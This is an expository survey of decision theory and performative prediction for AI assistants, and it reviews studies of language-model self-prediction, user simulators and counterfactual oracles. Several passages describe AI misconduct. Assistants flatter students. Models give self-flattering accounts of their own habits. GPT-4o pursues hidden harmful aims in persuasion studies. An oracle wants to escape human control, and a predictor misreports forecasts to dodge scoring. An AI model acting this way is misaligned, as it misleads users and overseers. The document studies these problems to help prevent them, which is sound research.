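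*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, treats a choice as a choice of what to believe. Scott Garrabrant contributed much of the idea, and Abram Demski set it out in detail along with its weaknesses. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a set of probabilities. A FixDT agent starts with a function b, which takes any set of probabilities p that the agent might adopt and gives the probabilities that would be correct if it adopted them. This is like Maya's reaction function, except that the world reacts to what the agent believes. The agent then follows two rules:

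- It may adopt p only if b(p) = p, so that the belief doesn't refute itself.
- Among the beliefs that pass this test, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

If b is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one belief passes.

Suppose the assistant always announces what it believes, and its students follow the S-shaped curve, for which forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all be accurate. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which of these the assistant should believe, but under FixDT, if it wants its students to finish, it should believe that they will. With Maya, the assistant has no such choice, because only 0.5 would be accurate. Announcing 1 would raise her chance of finishing to 0.8, but the assistant can't believe that she is certain to finish while knowing that her chance would be 0.8.

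FixDT can handle acts in the same way if the agent's beliefs control what it does. In the five-and-ten problem, the beliefs "I will take the five" and "I will take the ten" would both be self-fulfilling. The first is worth 5 and the second 10, so the agent adopts the second and takes the ten. It compares two consistent sets of beliefs and never has to work out what would follow from an act it knows it won't perform.

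This works only if b is right, and Demski doubts that an agent could learn b from experience. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses about its students, the true S-shaped curve and a false one in which a student's chance is always half the forecast. It averages the two by the weight it gives each. Under this average, a forecast of 1 no longer fulfils itself, and if the false hypothesis has more than a fifth of the weight, only a forecast of 0 does. The assistant therefore announces 0, and every student fails. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the assistant never finds evidence for the true one, and its students keep failing.

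According to Demski, an agent can probably learn the fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, because events keep confirming hypotheses that push beliefs towards them, but it is unlikely to learn the ones that repel. Whether a fixed point attracts or repels depends on how the world reacts, not on whether the outcome is good. In one of his examples, a news network reports honest forecasts of bank runs. These frighten depositors, so more banks fail than the network predicted, and it has to keep raising its figures. The network could report numbers 10% below its honest forecasts, but viewers might learn to add the 10% back, just as Maya subtracted the assistant's habitual 0.1.

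Defenders of FixDT correctly reply that every learner is ignorant about things it never tries. But most learners can experiment, and a FixDT agent can't try out a belief it considers self-refuting without breaking its first rule.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

FixDT's guarantee also depends on b being continuous, and a program that switches its behaviour at a sharp threshold breaks this condition. Fallenstein and colleagues found a way to deal with such programs. They imagine a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle follows this rule:

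- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The program that does the opposite of what it predicts asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than 0.5, then 1 − q is greater than 0.5, so the oracle must always answer yes. That would make q equal to 1, which is a contradiction. If q is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer no, which would make q equal to 0, also a contradiction. Only q = 0.5 is consistent. The oracle then answers yes or no with equal probability, and the program outputs 1 half of the time, so a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right.

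Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that follows this rule for all such programs at once. Randomness makes a consistent answer possible even where a reaction changes abruptly. Similarly, a forecast of 0.5 would have been true for the threshold students if half of those who heard it had worked hard and the other half had coasted, because half of them would then have finished.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two acts. Suppose it values the five-dollar bill at 0.5 and the ten-dollar bill at 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

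(1 + value of the ten − value of the five) / 2 = 0.75,

and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.5. The answer is yes, so it takes the ten. If the two values were equal, the probability would be exactly 0.5 and the oracle could choose for it. When several such agents interact, they play a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads half of the time.

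These agents follow causal decision theory (CDT). They avoid the five-and-ten problem because Fallenstein and colleagues assume that each agent has a separate program that works out what would happen if something replaced the agent's output with another one. The agent never has to derive this from facts about itself, the step that went wrong in the proof-based version. The oracle therefore resolves the regress and the diagonal case, but it leaves open where an agent should get its knowledge of the acts it won't perform.

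### A grain of truth

A real assistant would also have to learn how its users behave while they are learning about it. A Bayesian agent learns by giving each hypothesis on a list a prior probability, then raising the probabilities of those that predict events well. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that such agents learn to predict one another in a repeated game if each agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*, meaning roughly that they give some positive probability to what the other agents are actually doing.

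Under this condition, an agent's predictions become as good as if it had known the truth from the start. Meulemans and colleagues cite a limit on the error it makes while learning. If the agent gives the truth a prior probability of w, its total extra prediction error over an unlimited future is at most −log w, measured on a logarithmic scale. A prior of one in a thousand allows about 10 bits of extra error, the same as guessing at random on 10 predictable yes-or-no questions.

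The condition is hard to meet when the agents reason about one another. Suppose the assistant lists all the strategies it thinks Maya might follow, and she does the same for the assistant. The assistant works out its best strategy given its list, but that strategy may not be on Maya's list. If she adds it, her expectations change, and her own best strategy may become one that isn't on the assistant's list. A suitable list must already contain the best strategies for agents who use that same list.

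*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to build a list of strategies that includes the best strategies for agents who use the list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrected and extended that work. The later paper's list contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can follow, including all computable strategies. The agents' best strategies are also on this list because the oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it.

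Earlier results had suggested that no interesting set of strategies could work. John Nachbar proved that in many games no set can satisfy several reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic strategy that always picks something the randomising one was reasonably likely to do. Wyeth and colleagues' set breaks this condition because it includes a strategy that does something different from the first deterministic program in the first round, from the second program in the second round, and so on.

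Dean Foster and Peyton Young pointed out that rational players of matching pennies randomise only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. If a tiny random amount is added to each payoff, the two values will almost certainly differ. The players then stop randomising, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their list of games doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but no similar device will make two options exactly equal in value to a human user.

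### Predicting oneself and the user together

The agents in these constructions can predict others who are predicting them, but they need not treat their own behaviour as something to learn about. Wyeth and colleagues also study an agent that is unsure which strategy it will follow, predicts its later choices from its past ones, and picks the act that looks best given those predictions. They suggest that people plan similarly, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will eventually follow. But this agent keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns nothing about others from what it learns about itself.

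Meulemans and colleagues remove the separation between an agent and its environment. Each of their agents' hypotheses, called a *universe*, describes how both the agent and everything around it behave, so an agent's own act can change what it believes about its users.

Suppose the assistant thinks it is equally likely to be in either of two universes. In the first, assistants like it are frank 90% of the time, and users know this and disclose 90% of the time. In the second, both figures are 10%. As in the previous section, disclosure adds 10 to the assistant's score and flattery adds 1. The assistant considers only the present conversation and must choose its tone before it reads the user's message.

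If the assistant were frank, its frankness would be evidence for the first universe, whose probability would rise to 0.9. The chance of disclosure would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, for an expected score of 8.2. If the assistant flattered, the chance of disclosure would be 0.18 and the expected score would be 2.8, so the assistant is frank. A decoupled agent would put the chance of disclosure at 0.5 whether it was frank or flattered. It would flatter because it would expect a score of 6 from flattery and 5 from frankness.

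But this reason for frankness can disappear quickly. If the first user discloses, the assistant becomes almost 99% sure that it is in the first universe, because frankness and disclosure were each nine times as likely there as in the second. It could then explain a flattering reply as one of the 10% of exceptions in the first universe. Even after counting flattery as evidence for the second universe, it now expects 9.2 from flattery and only 9.0 from frankness. An accurate self-model can therefore undermine the cooperation that self-prediction first supported.

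Cooperation lasts longer if the hypotheses link each particular choice to someone else's. Meulemans and colleagues give an example with two identical agents who play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and care only about the current round. The agents don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same list. Each agent cooperates once

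α > m / (1 + m),

where m is the prior probability that a policy from the list would have produced the defections seen so far. At the start m is 1, so α must be above one half. If α is 0.4, both agents defect at first. But each round in which they act alike is further evidence that they are copies, and once m falls below two-thirds they cooperate and never stop. If α is too small, they defect forever. In this example a sudden defection would not look like an exception, because a copy would defect at the same moment.

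Meulemans and colleagues call the pattern that such agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. It has two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, which may treat its acts as evidence about the others.
- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

They prove that in repeated games whose players can see one another's moves, their agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. The agents' beliefs must contain a grain of truth and give every possible history a nonzero probability. The second requirement prevents the division by zero that Demski and Garrabrant described.

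An equilibrium of this kind can still be bad, because the agents' beliefs only have to be right about what happens, not about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose an assistant always flatters users because it believes they would leave if it were frank. Since it is never frank, it never sees evidence against this belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in the general setting, for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the best response. The problem can get worse when an agent treats its own acts as evidence, because it may take even the thought of departing from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The five-and-ten agent made a similar mistake when it proved that taking the ten would earn it nothing.

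### Does being part of the world favour EDT?

The agents described by Meulemans and colleagues treat their own acts as evidence, as evidential decision theory recommends. The paper gives two practical reasons for this design. It allows copies to cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma, and it matches how language models work, since they estimate the probability of what comes next given what came before. The paper also argues that the design is right in principle. Causal decision theory treats an act as if something outside the system had set it, which suits an agent outside the world it models. An embedded agent that did the same would ignore what its decision reveals.

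The argument from principle shows that an embedded agent can follow evidential decision theory (EDT), but not that EDT is correct. Fallenstein and colleagues also treat their agents as ordinary parts of the world, and those agents follow causal decision theory (CDT) without inconsistency. A defender of CDT can accept that her decision is evidence and use it to improve her predictions, while denying that she should choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome. Cooperation between copies supports EDT only for someone who already thinks the copies should cooperate.

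The design also bears on the philosophers' dispute. The ideal version of the agent has probabilities for its own acts, but when it plans, it considers only what would follow from each act, not how likely it is to choose that act. This partly fits Levi and Spohn's view. A more practical version plans one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict all its later choices, as Joyce and Hájek would allow. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, this version eventually does as well as full planning.

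### What changes when the user is a person

In principle, the ideal agent could learn to predict Maya, because its hypotheses include every computable universe and so cover any person whose behaviour a program could reproduce. She would not have to be Bayesian or resemble the agent, since the prediction theorem requires only that the agent's own beliefs contain a grain of truth.

The limit on its errors could still be far too loose to be useful. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how Maya reacts to forecasts, so the agent gives the right description a prior probability of about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem then allows a total error of 1,000 bits, as much as guessing at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Maya may finish the course before the agent has asked her that many. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn faster than this, though it might learn much faster, particularly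 if it has already worked with similar students.

No real assistant can be this agent, because no program can compute the agent's beliefs exactly. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but the program can't determine how close its guesses are at any given time. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that any practical version of the agent will probably lack a grain of truth, and they leave open how much this would hurt its predictions. The harm could be serious. For example, a user model that assumes every student reacts linearly, as Maya does, will stay wrong about students who react to a threshold, however much data it gets.

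The results about equilibrium also require every party to be an agent of this kind and all the agents to consult the same oracle, which ensures that their predictions of one another agree. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be a reasonable approximation for members of a common culture. Maya and her assistant share a language and have probably read some of the same books, but that is much weaker than having the same answers to every question about each other. An oracle also can't randomize Maya's choices for her, so if she reacts to a threshold, her forecast may still have no value that would prove true.

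The assistant's choices are also weaker evidence about its user than one copy's choices are about another's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect to find similar agents, because a universe in which two agents share code takes less information to describe, and simpler hypotheses deserve higher prior probabilities. This is persuasive for two copies of one model. A language model trained on human writing may resemble its users in some ways, but it doesn't follow that its choice to flatter is evidence of whether Maya has disclosed anything. An assistant that overestimated the resemblance would mistake its own inclinations for facts about her.

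People are easier to predict than ideal agents in one respect, because few reason through many levels of "it thinks that I think". An assistant can therefore often stop after two or three levels. To predict Maya, the assistant mainly needs to know what she has noticed about its habits, which may differ from how it would describe itself.

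## How well do language models predict themselves and their users?

To test how well a language model predicts itself, researchers ask what it would do in some situation, put it in that situation, and compare its prediction with its behavior. Models predict single short answers fairly well, but they are bad at predicting their habits, such as how often they give in to a user who disagrees. Maya's expectations of her assistant depend on such habits.

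### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict their own responses to prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. At first they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of prompts from 32.6% to 49.4%.

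A model might learn to predict itself from the examples alone, as any observer could. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. Researchers call this advantage *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer and then reads off the second character.

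This ability was narrow. The models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was right 74.5% of the time about whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, was right 76.5% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that the positive results may not show introspection. A model can answer questions about itself better than another model can, because differences in their training may make each a poor predictor of the other.

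More recent models show some advantage in predicting themselves without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a word up to ten places into their own answer, and to recognise which of five similar questions had produced an answer they had given. Across these and two other tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 could also partly predict which side of an ethical dilemma it would favour after reasoning, and its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. All of these predictions concern one response to one prompt.

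### Predicting a habit

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models know their own tendencies. They used nine behavioural evaluations, on topics including sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested twelve models from six companies, counting reasoning and non-reasoning versions separately.

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers a question correctly and a user then insists on a different answer. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in on each of many academic subjects and asked it to predict those rates. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if there is no relationship. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored 0.

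| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| About AI agents in general, from a similar description | +0.16 |
| About itself, from its record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| By a separate model, from the same record | +0.28 |
| About itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
| About AI agents in general, from the same items | +0.28 |
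| Average of other models' answers about themselves, from the same items | +0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

Comparisons suggest that the +0.24 reflects little if any self-knowledge. A model's predictions of what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same items matched its own behaviour as well as its predictions about itself did. Other models' answers about themselves matched its behaviour slightly better than its own answers did. And when Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers with every model's behaviour, the answers fitted the model that gave them (+0.27) barely better than they fitted the others (+0.25).

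In some evaluations, models behave too much alike for self-knowledge to matter. In the test of which subjects a model finds hard, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. But in some tests of agents that must follow a company's policy, the figure was about 97%, which left much model-specific behaviour to predict. Models may have a little self-knowledge, since predictions made from the exact items still had a correlation of 0.12 with behaviour after Blandfort and Pawar allowed for what other models do. They warn that this could reflect a good reading of the items instead of self-knowledge.

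Asking a model about itself clearly made its prediction more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given a description of the evaluation predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference was 9 points when they were given the exact items. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a mistaken user, whatever the subject.

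The wording of the answers suggests a reason. A model often answered "would you" questions with a policy, such as "I would not", and a rate of exactly zero, but it estimated a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. If Maya asks her assistant whether it flatters students, she may therefore learn what it treats as proper conduct but very little about how often it flatters them.

Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the self-reports of frontier models scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller ones (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a small improvement is still possible.

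### Training a model on its own record

Developers could try to teach a model about its own habits. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models, training each on its own record of yes-or-no answers. They chose a habit that varies a good deal between models: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no".

All four models became much better at predicting this gap in question categories they had not trained on. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how the models answered, moving Llama's gap by 0.27 and Gemma-4-31B's by only 0.05. If training changes a model's behaviour a lot, its predictions may partly describe how it behaved before training.

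Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem, the same kind as Maya's forecast. Training the model on a record of its behaviour changes that behaviour, so the record is no longer correct. Developers could measure the new behaviour, train on the new record and repeat until the prediction matches the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar ran only one round, which brought Gemma close to a fixed point. A model whose behaviour changes more with training might never reach one.

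Some of the apparent improvement on other evaluations arose because training made Llama more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict. After training, Llama's self-reports on a test of discrimination improved by 0.22, but the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Llama's behaviour, by 0.13. Since that average doesn't draw on Llama's self-reports, only the remaining 0.09 could reflect self-knowledge.

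Blandfort and Pawar also used the same style of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its habits rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They tentatively suggest that when a model processes a prompt, its *activations*, the numbers its network computes along the way, already contain information about the coming response, so training only has to connect the model's report to that information. On this account, how often the model does something across thousands of situations is not present in any single computation, so the model has to memorise it, and what it memorises about one kind of question does not carry over to another.

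### Evidence for and against privileged access

Explanations provide a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other models then predicted how the first would judge a similar case, with and without its explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

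(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. A rise from 70% to 80% would score one third.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even a stronger one. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to some of their own reasons. But the caution about differences between models also applies here. Even without examining itself, a model that simply argues for its answer will tend to mention the considerations that affect its answers in similar cases.

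The share of explanations that misled every predictor ranged from about 6% for the best models to 15% for the smallest. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn to predict what would change their behaviour. The researchers collected surprising behaviour from models' responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. They then trained models to predict whether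 such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. The researchers do not claim that this shows introspection. The models may have learned from the examples how such edits usually affect behaviour, which an outside observer might learn too.

Other researchers test for introspection by altering a model's activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition to this kind of experiment in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often still reported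 an injection, so they may have been detecting that something was odd without identifying the cause. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

Most of the evidence for privileged access concerns a single response or a judgement on a closely related case. Maya's assistant may have some idea of what it is about to tell her, but it would get a better estimate of how often it flatters students from a record of its conversations. The comparison in the table suggests that its developers should have a different model read that record.

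### Forecasting a change of belief

Predicting a user requires different knowledge from predicting oneself, but the useful tests again compare forecasts with measurements. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports such tests of four models, using transcripts from its study of conversations between people and GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim in some conversations, a benign hidden aim in others, and no hidden aim in the rest. Each model read the transcript and the person's initial rating of a belief, from 0 to 100, then predicted the rating after the conversation.

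The correlation between forecast and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The forecasts were therefore much better than chance at identifying whose ratings would change and in which direction, but they were poor at predicting how much any one person's ratings would change. Always forecasting no change would have given an average error of about 16 points, the average change in the ratings. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points. The other three models had average errors between 15.6 and 16.6, about the same as forecasting no change or slightly worse. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

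The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4o underestimated the change by 1.3 points on average, which the paper interprets as treating people's beliefs as more stable than they are. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-70B overestimated it by 2.1 and 2.8 points, and DeepSeek showed no clear bias. A developer could correct these average errors by adding or subtracting a constant, but the much larger errors in predictions for individuals would remain.

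Adding participants' demographic details and personality scores improved DeepSeek's forecasts but made almost no difference to the other models' forecasts. The forecasts were most accurate when the chatbot had used personal information for a harmful aim, with GPT-4o's correlation reaching 0.54. They were least accurate when it had used personal information for a benign aim, the condition closest to a well-meaning tutor, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. However, for three of the four models, the average size of the error did not differ reliably between conditions.

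Automated methods for detecting manipulative language could not replace a forecast. Of nine such measures from earlier research, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how much people were swayed, with a correlation of 0.14.

### People played by language models

Measuring how real people react is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to play the user, both to test agents and to train them. If the simulated user's reactions are unrealistic, an agent can learn to predict them perfectly and still mispredict real people.

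*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real customers. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also consistently gave more positive feedback than people did. This would be a serious flaw in training, because an agent rewarded by such users would seldom learn that it had annoyed someone.

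Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how well an agent will do with people, so a developer cannot simply lower the scores to correct them. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed none of the hardest tasks with simulated users but 30.8% of them with people in the United States. On some moderate tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with people.

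A simulated user may also fail to follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether the simulated user reveals information too early, invents facts or stops before the task is finished. Nearly a quarter of the runs in which the agent succeeded contained such a violation. A simulator could pass and still behave unlike any real person, because the benchmark doesn't measure realism.

The choice of simulator can determine what a study finds about relationships between people and chatbots. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) simulated 23,400 conversations to study *mind attribution*, or treating someone as having feelings, wishes or judgements. They recorded when users attributed a mind to the assistant and when the assistant made claims about its own mind or the user's. Four models played users with assigned characteristics, such as extraversion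 or attachment anxiety (a fear of being abandoned or unloved).

On average, attachment anxiety raised the share of a simulated user's messages that attributed a mind to the assistant by 13.4 percentage points. The increase was 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. None of the 13 characteristics had a statistically significant effect with all four models. The overall share of such messages also varied by model, from 17.8% to 52.9%. A developer's estimate of how an anxious user would respond could therefore depend heavily on which model played the user.

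Some reactions look more like role-play than human psychology. Describing a user as having either little or a great deal of experience with AI raised mind attribution by nearly the same amount.

In a test relevant to safety, Yan and colleagues told the assistant to be sycophantic. It then attributed a mind to itself much more often, but the simulated users hardly changed how often they attributed one to it. Real users might respond differently. The study had no human participants, and Yan and colleagues present its results as hypotheses to test on people. They also cite a comparison by Cohen and colleagues (2026) in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users.

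### Forecasting the effects of a policy over several weeks

None of these studies tested whether a model can forecast how its own habits will change people who use it for weeks. In the closest test, GPT-4o forecast the effects of conversations it had held itself. But it read the finished transcripts, so it didn't have to predict what it would say, and each participant had only one conversation.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) prompts a model to predict what a user would say next, given a conversation and a possible reply. This is closer to an agent predicting its own effects because the forecast depends on the reply it is considering, but it covers only the user's next turn. The paper also found that a language model is an unreliable judge of such forecasts and can give high scores to meaningless ones. A test of longer-term forecasts would need to score them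 against measured changes in people.

In such a test, researchers might take two versions of a tutor, one of which praises more readily, and randomly assign students to them for eight weeks. Before the trial, each version would forecast its own behaviour and its students' behaviour for each week, such as how often it will flatter them, how many will admit what they do not understand, and how well they will do on exercises without help. A third group with no tutor would show how much students change anyway. The researchers would keep the forecasts sealed and the models fixed, since training a tutor on its forecasts could change the behaviour it had predicted.

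The results could separate errors about the tutor from errors about its students. Let b be the share of replies in which the tutor flatters, and R(b) the share of students who are still open about their difficulties at the end. If b̂ and R̂ are the tutor's estimates of b and R, its total error is

R̂(b̂) − R(b) = [R̂(b̂) − R̂(b)] + [R̂(b) − R(b)].

The first bracket is the error from a wrong self-model, and the second is the error from a wrong user model. Suppose the tutor expects never to flatter, and its user model predicts that the share of students who are open will be R̂(b) = 0.9 − 0.5b, where b is the share of replies that flatter. In fact it flatters in 20% of replies, and the true share is R(b) = 0.9 − b. The tutor forecasts that 90% of students will be open, but only 70% are. With the same user model and the true rate of flattery, it would have forecast 80%. Half of the 20-point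 error therefore comes from misjudging its own habits, and half from misjudging how students react to them.

Blandfort and Pawar's controls would also help here. A tutor's forecast shows knowledge of its own effects only if it is more accurate than both a forecast about AI tutors in general and a forecast by a different model with the same information. The researchers could also tell some students in advance how much their tutor tends to praise, as Cen and colleagues told listeners how a music player would use their clicks. This would show whether the tutor can predict how students react to its reputation as well as to its messages.

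The forecasts would have to cover individual students as well as averages, because opposite changes can cancel out, as they may have among Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot users. If half of the students became more dependent on the tutor and the other half less, a forecast of no change for the group would look accurate.

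## Can an agent foresee its influence without exploiting it?

If Maya's assistant could forecast its own effects accurately, it could warn her teacher that a message was likely to discourage her. It could also use these forecasts to find the message that earned it the most reward, regardless of the effect on Maya. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep the foresight but prevent the exploitation. Some change the question a predictor answers, some change its reward, and one changes how developers train it from the start.

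### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that their oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape human control, and knows at least one answer that would lead its readers to release it.

Their *counterfactual oracle* gains nothing by giving that answer. In most cases people read what it wrote, but the system shuts the oracle down first and gives it no reward. Occasionally a random event, called an erasure, hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

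R = I · S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer, F is the quantity it was asked about, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. A hidden answer can't affect F, so honesty scores best again. The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer. For Maya this is 0.2, her chance of finishing when she hears no forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company that would earn b without a published forecast earned 0.7b + 0.6o if the public saw a forecast of o. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct hidden forecast was 6. Publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, and the only published forecast that would have been correct was 10.5.

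Heitzig (2026) objects in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that people who ask a question intend to read the answer, so they know that the oracle's assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". For example, when Maya hears that her chance is 0.2, it becomes 0.32.

For some questions, though, people need to know what would happen without the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that will turn out false because someone acted on them. A teacher who wants to know which students will drop out unless she helps them should prefer an answer of 0.2 to one of 0.5. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away real answers.

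The original design has practical limits too. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, and an automatic system must be able to check them. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the answer is hidden, they must still test the treatment. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second's answer. This rule would be very hard to enforce with a popular assistant, because if one copy gave Maya no forecast, she would probably ask another.

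Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers its designers believe are safe. It must maximize only the reward for its next answer, since a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. People read every answer, so the oracle can still make its own prediction come true, and they advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome would make it likely. An assistant that could only pick Maya's next lesson from an approved list would have few ways to manipulate her, but it also couldn't explain her mistakes.

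### A separate forecast for each choice

Many forecasts change an outcome by changing what someone decides to do. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic. Policy makers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half. Infections are always low with distancing and always high without it. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because a forecast above one half leads to distancing, which keeps infections low, and any other forecast leads to no distancing and high infections.

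The problem disappears if the forecaster makes two *conditional forecasts*, predicting many infections without distancing and few with it. Both remain true whatever the policy makers decide, because the forecast affects infections only through that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a forecaster knows only what can cause what, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the forecast affects the outcome solely through the conditions.

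That is harder to arrange for Maya. The assistant could give her one forecast for doing the weekly exercises and another for skipping them. But a gloomy forecast might make her do the exercises carelessly, which would affect her chance of finishing even if she did them all. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), a diner gets a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish, so the forecasts can still influence what the diner orders.

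Conditional forecasts also give a predictor a new reason to lie. In Hudson's main example, one type of intensive-care patient has a 90% risk of death, which extra care would reduce to 20%. The hospital asks for the risk with and without extra care and chooses the option with the lower forecast. If the predictor is honest, the patient gets the care, and the predictor's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports a risk above 90% with care, the patient doesn't get the care, so that forecast is never tested. The predictor is then scored only on its honest forecast of 90% without care, which has a lower expected error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

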